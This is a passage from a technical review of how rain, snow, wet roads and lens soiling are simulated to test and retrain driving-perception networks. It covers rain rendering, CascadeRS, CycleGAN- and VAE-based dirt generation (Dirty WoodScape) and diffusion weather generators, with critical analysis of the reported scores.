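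Halder and colleagues calculate the transmission through rain as exp(−0.312 × R^0.67 × distance), where R is the rainfall in mm per hour. They do not state the unit of distance, but only kilometres give plausible values. At 100 mm per hour, β is then about 0.007 per metre, visibility is about 440 m, and an object 50 m away keeps 71% of its contrast. Rain reduces contrast much less than fog because its water is in larger drops. The same volume of water divided into droplets a thousandth as wide blocks a thousand times the area.

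Water on the ground changes how the road reflects light. A dry road scatters light in all directions and looks about equally bright from every angle, while a wet road acts like a blurred mirror. The sky, tail lights and parked cars appear upside down in the asphalt, and glare can hide lane markings. Puddles give sharper reflections, but ripples from raindrops break them up.

Tyres also throw up spray, which acts like a dense patch of fog behind each vehicle. If one metre of spray lets 60% of the light through, a plume 4 m deep lets through 0.6⁴, or 13%. The car in front can therefore be hard to see even when the rest of the road is clear. Spray moves with the traffic and depends on speed, tyres and water depth, so a uniform fog layer reproduces it poorly.

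### Snow in the air and on the road

Snowflakes are larger than the drops they melt into. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) simulates snow for lidar by drawing the diameters of the melted drops from a measured distribution and multiplying them by a factor of 1 to 5, low for wet, compact snow and high for dry, branched flakes. A dry flake that contains as much water as a 1 mm drop can therefore be 5 mm across, which *EBSnoR* (2022) takes as a reasonable maximum.

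Flakes also fall slowly, at around 1 m/s. In front of a parked car, a 5 mm flake takes 5 milliseconds to fall by its own width, so it covers a point for half of a 10-millisecond exposure, compared with 4% for the raindrop. The flake is also white and mostly opaque. Half a metre from the lens, it can hide a pedestrian 50 m away, and it is usually out of focus. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) imitates this with pictures of flakes, which it scales in inverse proportion to their distance, makes more or less transparent depending on that distance, and blurs.

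When a car drives through snow, the flakes seem to fly towards the camera. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) acknowledges that its simulated snow lacks this motion. In most of its images, flakes hide between 13% and 22% of the frame.

Heavy snowfall appears in the image as large flakes nearby and a fog-like veil of flakes too distant to distinguish. In a blizzard, wind also lifts settled snow, and the veil can become so dense that little beyond the nearest cars is visible. The fog law describes the average loss of contrast, but gusts make the actual loss vary from second to second. Snow also removes edges that detectors need. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that flakes melt into slush on the camera's window and may refreeze into an opaque layer, which counts as soiling.

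Settled snow remains a problem long after the air has cleared, because it covers lane markings and kerbs. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) presents 80,000 images of German country roads, made in the open driving simulator CARLA, with no snow or one of three depths of it. A lane-detection network placed 92% of lane points correctly to within 5 pixels on summer roads, 56% on roads with light snow that left the markings visible, and 4% on fully covered roads.

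Training on snowy images raised the score on snow-covered roads to between 75% and 85%. The network presumably learned to infer the lane from the shape of the road and its surroundings. But its accuracy in three dimensions, which a steering system needs, reached at most 28% on these roads, against 94% in summer. Gamerdinger and colleagues got 73% by instead detecting roadside posts and calculating the lane from their standard spacing. A simulator has an advantage for such tests because it contains the exact position of the markings under the snow.

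### Adding measured rain to photographs

Computer-generated rain for testing driving software goes back at least to Hospach, Müller and Bringmann (2016), in *Simulation of Falling Rain for Robustness Testing of Video-Based Surround Sensing Systems*. They added falling rain to recorded video, simulated the camera's properties and tested a lane detector on the result. Halder and colleagues went further in 2019 with a method that takes a clear photograph and a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, extended it. It works as follows:

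1. Software estimates the distance of every pixel, from camera and lidar data for KITTI and from single images for Cityscapes. It then aligns the distances with the edges of objects so that the veil does not spill over them.
2. The rain formula above veils the image to represent drops smaller than a pixel.
3. A particle simulator places all drops wider than 1 mm in front of the camera and calculates where each one is when the shutter opens and closes. It includes the car's speed, taken from GPS or, where none exists, drawn at random.
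4. For each drop, the program picks the best-fitting streak from a library and stretches it between the two positions. Columbia University's *About the Database* describes the library's streaks, which cover many directions of light and view and ten patterns of wobble, since drops change shape as they fall.
5. The program estimates the light around the drop by extending the photograph into a full sphere. It sets the streak's brightness to 94% of the average light within the drop's 165° view plus 6% of the average over the whole sphere.
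6. It blurs the streak according to its distance and blends it with the background in proportion to the time the drop spends on each pixel.
7. It restores the average brightness of the original image, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

The method's main strength is its link to a measured rainfall rate, which lets testers find the rate at which a detector fails. It is slow, taking about two minutes per Cityscapes image at 100 mm per hour on one processor core. It also draws streaks without checking whether an object should hide them, and separates streaks from veil more sharply than they are in real rain. Its largest omission is the effect of water on the ground, including splashes, puddles and reflections.

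Tremblay and colleagues tried to make images look wet with a generative network trained on clear and rainy photographs, used alone or with physically simulated rain drawn on top. The network made convincing wet roads but invented details, such as the reflection of a pole that did not exist. It also blurred the whole image, probably because its rainy training photographs had drops on the lens.

In the 2019 user study, 35 people rated the realism of rain, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 1. Real photographs scored 0.78, physical rain 0.57 and the best earlier method 0.41. A year later, 67 people gave real photographs 0.77, the generative network 0.68, the combination 0.52 and physical rain 0.44. The network looked the most realistic of the simulation methods but offered no control over the amount of rain. When asked what had influenced their ratings, people named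 both falling rain and wetness for real photographs. The network conveyed only wetness, and physical rain conveyed only falling rain.

### How far the scores fell, and what retraining recovered

Relative to clear weather, the main reported losses are about 15% for object detection and 60% for segmentation, and the error in estimated depth grows sixfold. These figures apply to networks designed between about 2015 and 2019, such as YOLOv2 for detection and PSPNet for segmentation, and are a poor guide to what current networks would lose. They also depend on extreme rain. The tests went up to 200 mm per hour, a rate that Halder and colleagues note usually lasts only minutes outside the tropics.

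Six detectors on KITTI lost at least 12% at that rate, and three of them lost 25% to 30%. Fog reduced their scores steadily, while rain affected them more erratically because a streak may or may not cross a small object. Six segmentation networks on Cityscapes lost almost 60% in strong rain but as little as 30% in heavy fog. One of the best three in clear weather lost 85% and came last. Many of these images look only mildly rainy to a person, so the fine pattern of streaks seems to disturb the networks more than the missing light does. For depth, physical rain alone tripled the error at 200 mm per hour. The sixfold figure also includes the effect of the generated wet look, which made errors 80% to 100% worse at the same rainfall rate.

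On nuScenes, another driving dataset, YOLOv2 fell from 34.6% to 20.4% mAP at 200 mm per hour, a relative loss of 41%, so the 15% figure is not a general estimate.

Tremblay and colleagues then retrained networks on 1,000 images with synthetic rain, increasing it in steps from 25 to 100 mm per hour, because training from the start with heavy rain failed. They tested the results on real rainy photographs from nuScenes:

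| Task | Clear | Real rain | Real rain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | 32.5% | 16.3% | 19.7% |
| Segmentation (average precision) | 40.8% | 18.7% | 25.6% |
| Depth (squared relative error) | 2.96% | 3.53% | 3.29% |

Retraining improved detection by 21% and segmentation by 37%. The reported depth gain was 8%, though the printed errors give about 7%. In 2019, Halder and colleagues had measured a 15% gain for a different detector. The segmentation result comes from only 25 rainy images, which the team labelled by hand. Retraining on physically simulated rain alone did not improve depth estimation, probably because that network learns by matching successive frames and rain streaks do not match between them. Using another network to remove the rain from the image, instead of retraining, gave a lower detection score (18.3%) but a smaller depth error (3.09%).

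Training on simulated streaks improved results on the rainy nuScenes photographs, even though no falling rain is visible in them. The photographs are dark and have blurred drops on the lens. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to rely on more robust features. If so, training on other kinds of disturbance might have helped as much, and the result is weak evidence that the simulated streaks resemble real ones. Retraining recovered only about a fifth of the loss in detection and a third of the loss in segmentation.

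### Newer simulators and wet surfaces

More recent work uses physical rendering to train networks that add rain to images. Zhou and colleagues built three virtual street scenes in the graphics program Blender and rendered 3,200 pairs of clean and rainy images, by day and night, at rainfall rates of 5 to 200 mm per hour. Their network receives the positions of the streaks and learns how to light them, so that streaks near a coloured street lamp take on its colour. Earlier datasets mostly contained grey daytime streaks.

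A later version, *Learning from Rendering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), connects the generator to CARLA, which supplies labels and a clean version of each rainy image. Training on this data raised segmentation mIoU by 5% to 8% on synthetic extreme rain. The abstract also reports a significant improvement in real extreme rain but gives no figure. The earlier version omits splashes and wet ground.

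*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) presents CascadeRS, a method that concentrates on the ground. Existing networks first estimate distances and mark the road and pavement. The program then flips the part of the image above the ground upside down, blurs it and blends it into the road at up to 75% strength. Next, it cuts puddles out of a smooth random pattern, restricts them to the ground and adds ripples to their reflections. Finally, it adds fog and ten layers of rain streaks. The method needs no training on rainy photographs and leaves objects where they are, whereas an image generator that the team tried sometimes removed road users.

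CascadeRS leaves out some of the physics. It creates rain streaks by stretching random dots instead of simulating drops, and its intensity scale of 0 to 100 is not linked to millimetres per hour. A tester can therefore compare two networks at level 60 but cannot say what weather that level represents.

In a survey of 77 people, 61% of ratings for CascadeRS images were in the top two of five levels. For TPSeNCE, a generative method, the share was 60% after the team discarded its flawed images. When people ranked four versions of the same scene, CascadeRS received 2,015 points, TPSeNCE 1,718 and the 2019 physics-based rain simulation 1,131. Adding reflections to streaks improved the ranking more than adding puddles did.

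CascadeRS does less well on an automatic measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance. This compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean greater similarity. Compared with real rain images from the ACDC dataset, CascadeRS averaged 123 over all rain intensities, slightly worse than the 118 for clean photographs. Its light rain scored better, at 99, and its heavy rain much worse, at 165. The average is poor partly because ACDC's images often show drops on the lens, which CascadeRS does not simulate. Compared with another collection of real rain images, CascadeRS scored 98, better than the 132 for clean photographs.

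All three segmentation networks tested lost accuracy as the rain increased. Adding reflections to the rain streaks caused the largest further loss, and adding puddles lowered accuracy only slightly more. A test that shows rain over a dry road therefore leaves out much of the difficulty.

Tijink and colleagues tested detection with DINO Teacher, a 2025 model. Its average precision fell from 32.2% on clean Cityscapes images to 26.4% in synthetic rain at intensity 50 and 19.9% at intensity 100, close to the 19.1% it reached in ACDC's real rain. The agreement is partly coincidental, because synthetic rain gave lower scores than real rain for small objects but higher scores for large ones. For small objects, the score fell from 5.9% on clean images to 1.1% in the heaviest synthetic rain, but only to 3.8% in real rain. For large objects, it was 46.8% in synthetic rain and 41.7% in real rain. The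 simulation thus hides distant objects too much and affects close ones too little. ACDC also shows different streets, which may account for some of its lower scores.

Retraining with CascadeRS images mostly helped networks recognise the ground. When 30% of the training images were rainy, the segmentation network SegFormer improved in real rain by 10 percentage points of IoU for road and 13 for pavement. Another network, GCNet, improved by 19 and 23 points. SegFormer's mean IoU stayed about the same (42.6% before, 42.2% after) because it also lost 13 points for buses and 11 for bicycles, both rare in the training data. GCNet's rose from 35.5% to 39.3%. None of the mixtures of clean and rainy images clearly improved detection in real rain. The detector's eight classes do not include road or pavement, so better simulation of wet ground offers little direct help in detecting people and vehicles.

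## Generating soiled images and their masks with adversarial networks

Ray tracing and fixed rules require someone to describe how dirt affects light. This is feasible for a round water drop but hard for dried mud, whose colour, thickness and outline follow no simple formula. A generative network instead learns what mud looks like from photographs. *Let's Get Dirty*, by Uřičář and colleagues (released in 2019, published in 2021), uses such a network to add dirt to a clean photograph and produce the soiling mask.

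### Two networks trained against each other

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given image is real rather than generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until the fake money is indistinguishable from the real money.

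Training uses a single score for both networks:

V = average of log D(real) + average of log(1 − D(generated))

D is the discriminator's output, between 0 and 1. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If it cannot distinguish them, it gives every image 0.5, and V falls to 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best possible discriminator, V reaches this minimum only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

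The best possible discriminator compares how common an image is in the real and generated sets. If a pattern of mud appears in 3 of every 1,000 real images but only 1 of every 1,000 generated ones, this discriminator outputs 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 for that pattern. The generator can then lower V by producing the pattern more often. The discriminator's output guides this change, so nobody has to specify what mud looks like.

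The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and training is harder in practice. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so the score gives the generator little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(generated) instead. A generator can also collapse, producing nearly the same image whatever random numbers it receives. For soiling, this could mean thousands of images with only a few mud patterns.

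### CycleGAN

A plain GAN generates whole images from scratch, but a perturbation test needs dirt added to a particular street scene. Image-to-image translation can do this because it turns a given image into another version of itself. Earlier methods learned the translation from paired images, but soiling researchers lack pairs of clean and soiled images.

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) presents CycleGAN, which needs only two unpaired collections of images. For soiling, these are a set of clean images and a set of soiled ones, which may show different streets. CycleGAN trains two generators at once, each with its own discriminator. Generator G turns clean images into soiled ones, and F does the reverse.

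The adversarial score alone is not enough, because it only requires the output to look like a dirty photograph. G could turn a picture of a car park into a convincing picture of a muddy motorway. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which compares each image with the result of translating it there and back:

cycle loss = average of |F(G(clean)) − clean| + average of |G(F(soiled)) − soiled|

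If a pixel has brightness 120 in the clean image, 60 in the soiled version and 110 after cleaning, it adds 10 to the cycle loss, the difference between 120 and 110. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses.

Their tests show that both kinds of loss are needed. When the network turned Cityscapes photographs into maps of object classes, the mIoU was 0.02 with the cycle loss alone, 0.07 with the adversarial loss alone and 0.16 with both. With only the adversarial loss, the network produced the same map for every photograph. A method trained on real pairs reached 0.32, so learning without pairs gave considerably worse maps.

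A further term, the identity loss, applies when a generator receives an image that is already of the desired kind. G should leave a soiled image as it is, and F should leave a clean one alone:

identity loss = average of |G(soiled) − soiled| + average of |F(clean) − clean|

Zhu and colleagues introduced the identity loss because their generator often turned paintings of daytime scenes into photographs of sunsets. Neither of the other losses prevents such a change of tint, as long as translating the image back reverses it. Uřičář and colleagues note that the identity loss improves CycleGAN's results significantly.

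Opaque mud is poorly suited to a round trip between clean and soiled images. If a lump of mud hides a parked car, F cannot recover the car's appearance, yet the cycle loss penalizes every wrong pixel. Training could reduce this loss by making the mud thinner than real mud, or by leaving faint traces of the car in it that a person would overlook. Either would make the generated soiling easier for a network to see through than real soiling.

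### First attempts at generated dirt

The first trial at Valeo used CycleGAN on its own. In *Yes, we GAN*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) sorted their recordings into clean and soiled images and trained the two generators. After a few passes through the data, the generators began to locate the soiled areas, although no one had marked those areas in the images.

The generators also learned features unrelated to dirt. Most of the clean images contained the shadow of the car's body, so the cleaning generator added one. The soiled images mostly came from cloudy days, so the soiling generator learned the cloudy weather along with the mud. This is a serious fault in a perturbation test, because if a detector misses a cyclist in the generated image, the cause may be either the mud or the changed light.

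CycleGAN also produces only one pattern of dirt for each clean image, so the tester cannot choose a different or larger one. The team therefore tried MUNIT, which separates the content of an image from its style so that the user can vary the style. The output had many artefacts, and in *SoilingNet* Uřičář and colleagues reported that they could not get the training to converge to reasonable results.

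The benefit for soiling detection was small at this stage. In *SoilingNet*, adding GAN images to the training data raised the share of soiled cases that the network found (the true positive rate) from 55% to 58%, while false alarms stayed at 14%.

### The baseline pipeline

*Let's Get Dirty* keeps CycleGAN but uses only the dirty parts of its output. The authors call this their baseline pipeline, and it works as follows:

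1. CycleGAN's generator adds dirt to a copy of the clean image at a quarter of the original width and height. The reduction saves memory and training time.
2. A segmentation network finds the dirt in the generated image. The team trained it on real soiled images from WoodScape with hand-drawn polygons around the dirt. The polygons are coarse, but the network's outlines follow the dirt more closely.
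3. A Gaussian filter, which replaces each mask value with a weighted average of the values around it, softens the edges of the mask.
4. A super-resolution network, which estimates a sharper and larger version of an image, enlarges the mask and the dirty image fourfold in each direction.
5. The program combines the enlarged dirty image with the original photograph by the blending formula, in which the generated image takes the place of the contaminant and the mask supplies m.

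Suppose the generator puts mud on the road and also darkens the sky from brightness 210 to 170. The mask is 0 in the sky, so the final image keeps the original 210. Where the mask is 1, the final image shows the mud as the generator drew it. The blending removes the cloudy weather and false shadows everywhere outside the dirt. It also keeps most of the photograph at full resolution, although the generator worked with only a sixteenth of the pixels.

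At the edges, the mask value overstates the amount of dirt. The generated image already shows some of the scene through thin dirt, and the blending then adds more of the original. If the generated dirt hides half of the scene at a pixel where m is also 0.5, the final pixel is only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, dirt. This affects a narrow rim of solid mud but could affect an entire patch of thin dust, so the masks are not reliable measurements of opacity.

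### Why the annotation is free

The pipeline needs a mask to blend the images, and this mask also serves as the annotation because it always marks the area that changed.

This holds even when the segmentation network misses some dirt. If it overlooks a fleck of mud in the generated image, the mask is 0 there, so the fleck never reaches the final image and the label is still right. It is worse if the network marks a clean patch of road as dirt, because the program then pastes in the generator's slightly altered version of that patch and labels it as soiling. Anyone checking such a dataset should therefore look mainly for marked areas without visible dirt.

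To test the masks, Uřičář and colleagues had people annotate a random 5% of the generated images. The manual and automatic masks agreed with an mIoU of 93.2%. Part of the remaining difference comes from the manual masks, which were sometimes visibly worse than the automatic ones, especially at the boundary of the dirt.

The program can also reuse the dirt and mask it has generated by blending them into any other image. A tester can put the same mud in front of many street scenes or keep it in place through a whole video. Running CycleGAN separately on every frame would not guarantee that the dirt stays in place, as dried mud does. Reuse works best with opaque dirt, because semi-transparent areas still contain some of the original scene.

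### Why the pipeline fails for water

Uřičář and colleagues present the pipeline as a method for opaque soiling. A water drop shows a miniature of the scene around it, so a drop pasted from an image of one street into an image of another would show the wrong buildings and sky.

CycleGAN is also poorly suited to drawing drops, which move and invert parts of the scene. Zhu and colleagues found that it often succeeds in changing colour and texture, which is mostly what mud on a lens does, but rarely in changing shape. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the image.

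More recent work on drops has returned to explicit rules. Eberhardt (2025), in *Clarity Amidst Blur*, describes a deterministic method for drawing droplets on camera lenses, with a simplified procedure for large ones. On real pairs of clear and soiled images, the method had a lower mean squared pixel error than existing methods and competitive structural similarity. Training the detector YOLOv7 on the synthetic images made it more robust, especially when large drops obstructed the lens.

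### How a variational autoencoder learns the shapes of dirt

The pipeline doesn't let the tester control where the dirt goes. A clean photograph gives no indication of where mud should land, and infinitely many patterns would be equally valid. DirtyGAN, the second method in *Let's Get Dirty*, therefore generates the mask first, using a variational autoencoder, and then generates the dirt.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. To represent thousands of mask pixels in a few numbers, the code must keep the most important features, such as the size and position of each patch of dirt. But an ordinary autoencoder is a poor source of new masks. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a randomly chosen code usually decodes to something meaningless, because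 training does not organise the codes between those of the training images.

A variational autoencoder organises them. Doersch (2016), in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders*, describes how the encoder outputs a range of codes for each image instead of a single one. The range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. During training, the decoder receives a random code from this range and has to rebuild the image from it. The training also adds a penalty for ranges that differ from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each number in the code, the penalty is:

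½ × (σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²)

The penalty is 0 if μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the encoder gives a mask a narrow range of codes far from the centre, say μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is ½ × (0.01 + 4 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8. Training therefore moves the ranges of different masks towards the centre and widens them, so that they overlap. Where two ranges overlap, the same code can stand for either mask, and the decoder makes the smallest errors if the two masks are similar. Neighbouring codes therefore come to represent similar patterns of dirt.

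New masks then come from mixing the codes of two existing ones:

z = a × z1 + (1 − a) × z2

Here z1 and z2 are the codes of two real masks and a is a number between 0 and 1. If z1 = (2, 0), z2 = (0, 1) and a = 0.25, the new code is (0.5, 0.75). This code lies three quarters of the way from z1 to z2, and the decoder turns it into a pattern that nobody has drawn.

Suppose one mask has a patch of mud on the left and another has it slightly further right. Mixing their codes should give a single solid patch at an intermediate position. Averaging the masks pixel by pixel would not work, because it would give two overlapping patches, each at half strength. Uřičář and colleagues use pairs of codes that lie close together, presumably because the path between very different patterns could lead through implausible ones.

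Increasing a in small steps gradually changes one pattern into another. The paper suggests using such sequences to imitate moving soiling, such as drops in heavy rain. The movement would look smooth, but the autoencoder does not model gravity or airflow, so the drops might not run down the glass or merge as real ones do.

### DirtyGAN

DirtyGAN combines the autoencoder with a modified CycleGAN. To soil a clean image, it takes a new mask from the decoder, and the generator changes only the area inside that mask. To clean a real soiled image, it uses the segmentation network to find the dirt, and the cleaning generator changes only that area. Both processes use a blending step similar to the one in the baseline pipeline.

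Restricting the translation to the mask during training should also help with the cloudy skies. In the baseline pipeline, CycleGAN learns to change the weather, and the mask then discards most of the result. DirtyGAN's generator cannot alter the sky outside the mask, so it can reduce its losses only by generating more realistic soiling.

With DirtyGAN, the tester chooses the mask before generating the dirt and could, for instance, cover the lower left corner of the image and leave the rest clean. In the baseline pipeline, the mask is known only after CycleGAN has added the dirt.

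One drawback is that Uřičář and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the hand-drawn polygons, so it learned to outline mud as annotators do, with straight edges and without small splashes. The baseline pipeline's masks follow the generated dirt itself and can contain finer detail.

It is largely unknown how well DirtyGAN works. The paper describes DirtyGAN's results as similar to the baseline pipeline's but gives no separate scores for them. The team used the baseline pipeline to produce the main public dataset and the segmentation results.

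### Dirty WoodScape and Dirty Cityscapes

*WoodScape* (2019) provides labels for nine tasks, including soiling detection, and more than 10,000 of its images have semantic labels in 40 classes. Uřičář and colleagues applied the baseline pipeline to 10,000 WoodScape images and called the result Dirty WoodScape. Each soiled image comes with its clean counterpart, the original semantic labels and a mask that shows soiling in white and everything else in black. Dirty Cityscapes is the equivalent for the Cityscapes street images, although the generator was trained on fisheye photographs.

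This transfer makes the method useful beyond one carmaker's cameras, but the optics may not match. Dirt on a fisheye lens has wide, soft edges, and the same dirt would look different on the ordinary cameras used for Cityscapes.

*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds soiling patterns from WoodScape to the camera images of nuScenes, along with simulated dirt, water blur and scratches. A program creates the simulated dirt without a GAN by dividing the image into a 10 by 10 grid, placing random patches in each cell and making them stronger over bright areas. The simulated dirt can be light, moderate or heavy. Dirty WoodScape has no severity levels, but a tester can calculate from each mask how much of the image is covered.

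### Generated dirt as training data for finding real dirt

The most convincing experiment in *Let's Get Dirty* tests a network on real photographs. Uřičář and colleagues trained the same soiling segmentation network on four sets of images and tested it on 2,000 real soiling images:

| Training images | Score on real images |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.41% |
| 8,000 real | 73.95% |
| 8,000 real, doubled by flipping and changing contrast | 78.20% |
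| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.71% |

Adding generated images raised the score by almost 18 percentage points, though some of this gain could come from having twice as many images. In the third row, which has the same number of images, conventional changes to the real images raised the score by only about 4 points, so generated dirt added a further 13.5 points.

A network trained only on the generated images did poorly. The paper attributes this to the images' limited variety. Another reason may be that the pipeline makes only opaque soiling, so the training images contained no water drops. If the test labels are coarse polygons, they could also have lowered the score, because a network that has learned tight outlines would be penalized where it is more accurate than the labels.

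The column heading in the published table contains both "accuracy" and "mIoU", so it is unclear what the score measures. The lowest value, 47.41%, suggests mIoU. According to Beránek and colleagues, about 61% of pixels in the public part of the WoodScape soiling data have some soiling. A network that labelled every pixel as soiled would therefore reach 61% pixel accuracy on such data, but its mIoU over the two classes would be about 30%. The 2,000 test images may have a different share of soiled pixels, so this reading is plausible but not certain.

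The size of the gain is also uncertain. The paper gives one score per training set, without repeated runs, and does not state whether the 2,000 test images were kept out of the training of CycleGAN and the mask network. If they were not, the generated images could have carried information about the test images into the training data. The public soiling dataset also contains many label errors, and Beránek and colleagues found frames from the same scenes in both its training and test folders. A similar overlap here would inflate the scores of all three networks trained on real images, but would not by itself explain the large gap between them.

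### Whether people can tell the difference

Uřičář and colleagues also showed people a random series of real and artificial soiling images and asked them which were real. Some participants knew nothing about computer vision, while others worked with soiling data every day. The researchers chose real images with scenes similar to those in the generated ones, so that participants could not tell them apart by location.

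The non-experts could not tell the difference. Experts sometimes recognised a fake because the pattern was new to them or the texture was blurry. The blur may come from generating the dirt at a quarter of the size. The paper concludes that image quality is satisfactory in 95% of cases, but it does not give the number of participants or the share of correct answers, so the figure is more an overall impression than a measurement.

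Zhu and colleagues ran a stricter test of CycleGAN on maps and aerial photographs. They showed 25 people per method a real and a generated image side by side and asked them to click on the real one. Each person had 10 practice rounds with feedback, followed by 40 that counted. CycleGAN's images passed as real in 27% of the rounds for aerial photographs and 23% for maps, while indistinguishable fakes would pass in 50%.

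The soiling images have an advantage in such a test because everything outside the mask is a real photograph. People who cannot spot a fake may not know what mud on a fisheye lens looks like, and later researchers criticised these images as unrealistic. For a perturbation test, it also matters less whether the images look real than whether a network reacts to the generated dirt as it would to real dirt.

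### The effect on recognising the street

The paper's last experiment measures how soiling affects semantic segmentation of the street scene. The 10,000 clean-soiled pairs of Dirty WoodScape were divided 80 to 20 into training and test images. The team trained one DeepLabV3+ network on the clean versions and another on the soiled versions, then tested both on both kinds of image. They repeated the experiment with Cityscapes. The scores are mIoU:

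| Dataset | Training images | Clean test images | Soiled test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | Clean | 56.6% | 34.8% |
| WoodScape | Soiled | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| Cityscapes | Clean | 38.1% | 26.6% |
| Cityscapes | Soiled | 35.5% | 38.0% |

On WoodScape, soiling cost the clean-trained network 21.8 points, or 39% of its score. Training on soiled images won back 13.4 of those points but lowered the score on clean images by 4.5. On Cityscapes, the loss was 11.5 points, and training on soiled images recovered nearly all of it at a cost of 2.6 points on clean images. (The paper's text also mentions a degradation of 16.1% after training on soiled images, which does not follow from these figures.)

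The loss of 21.8 points mixes two effects. Opaque mud hides objects, and it may also cause mistakes in areas that are still visible. If mud covers 30 of a car's 100 pixels and the network finds exactly the other 70, the IoU for the car is 0.7, even though the network has made no avoidable mistake. Mistakes in the clean part would be more worrying, because they would mean that mud in one corner affects recognition elsewhere.

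The paper does not separate the two effects, and it describes the labels in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It first says that soiling is an additional class that counts as unknown, which left the network with fewer labelled pixels to learn from. Elsewhere it says that the labels under the dirt are used, so that the network learns to fill in what is hidden. The whole loss comes from visible areas if the score leaves out the soiled pixels, but much of it is unavoidable if the score includes them. Separate scores inside and outside the soiling mask would show where the loss occurs, and the masks needed for this already exist.

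It is also questionable whether a car's network should fill in hidden areas. A network can often guess correctly that the area behind a lump of mud is road, because most of its surroundings are road. This raises the mIoU, but the guess is least reliable in the most important cases, such as when the mud hides a child. Uřičář and colleagues describe such predictions as less reliable than those on clean images and prone to overfitting.

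The recovery after training on soiled images is weaker evidence than it looks, because the soiled test images come from the same pipeline as the training images. Both sets share the generator's range of patterns, its colours and the slight blur from the fourfold enlargement. A network can learn these features without getting better at handling real mud. If the generator leaves faint traces of the hidden scene in the dirt, the network can learn to use those too, and the paper reports no check for them.

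On Cityscapes, the network trained on soiled images scored 38.0% on soiled test images but only 35.5% on clean ones. This is suspicious because mud removes information and should not improve recognition. The network seems to have adapted so closely to the generated images that it found ordinary photographs harder. Tremblay and colleagues, who trained on synthetic rain but tested on real rain, recovered only about a third of the loss in segmentation performance.

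This problem does not affect the clean-trained networks, since they had never seen the generator's output. Their losses of 21.8 and 11.5 points fairly measure how these networks respond to this generated dirt. How well the figures predict losses on a muddy road depends on how closely the generated dirt resembles real dirt.

Uřičář and colleagues could have run a test using real dirt, because they had already recorded videos with paired clean and soiled views for *Desoiling Dataset*. They could have checked whether training on Dirty WoodScape brings a network's output on the soiled view closer to its output on the clean one. Training on images from the baseline pipeline and testing on images from DirtyGAN would have been even easier, but success would have proved less because the two methods are similar.

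## Diffusion and video models that add weather and dirt

Most new weather generators for driving video use diffusion models instead of GANs. They can use a clear recording and a short description to produce snow on the road, spray behind the tyres and drops on the windscreen. The usefulness of the result depends largely on its labels. The original recording's boxes and lane lines still apply only if the generator left every object in place. The added snow or dirt has no label unless a mask guided the generator or another network finds the affected pixels afterwards.

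### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in small steps. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, use a common variant called flow matching, which works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses a real video into a smaller set of numbers, the latents. DirtyGAN uses the same kind of encoder for its masks.
2. A program mixes each latent z with random noise: mixture = t × noise + (1 − t) × z, where t lies between 0 and 1.
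3. The network receives the mixture and t, and learns to predict noise − z, the direction from the video towards the noise.
4. To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted direction until t = 0. RealWeather takes 35 steps.
5. A decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels.

Suppose z is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting a quarter of that prediction from the mixture gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the original value. With pure noise, countless videos would fit, so the first prediction is only a rough average, and each further step narrows the range of possible videos.

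### Keeping the street in place

Given only the text "a street in heavy snow", the model makes up a street. Conditioning adds inputs from an existing recording. A depth map fixes how far away things are, an edge or line drawing fixes their outlines, and a segmentation map fixes which areas are road, car or sky.

More detailed inputs preserve the scene better but limit how much the weather can change. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *AutoAWG*, a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, by changing street images to show fog, rain, snow or night. They used an image-text model to check whether each frame showed the desired condition, and a detector to look for road users and other traffic elements.

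| Input that guides the generator | Frames with the desired condition | Detection mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map | 100% | 52.5% |
| Rough sketch | 100% | 53.3% |
| Detailed line drawing | 56% | 65.2% |
| All three over the whole image | 54% | 66.7% |
| All three, chosen by region | 96% | 63.9% |
| The same, with extra training weight on objects | 95% | 65.9% |

The line drawing includes even the texture of bark, which leaves little freedom to add snow to a tree. AutoAWG therefore keeps these lines only for critical objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. It uses the depth map across the whole image and the rough sketch everywhere except the sky. The mAP column overstates the damage to objects because realistic fog and darkness also make intact objects harder to detect.

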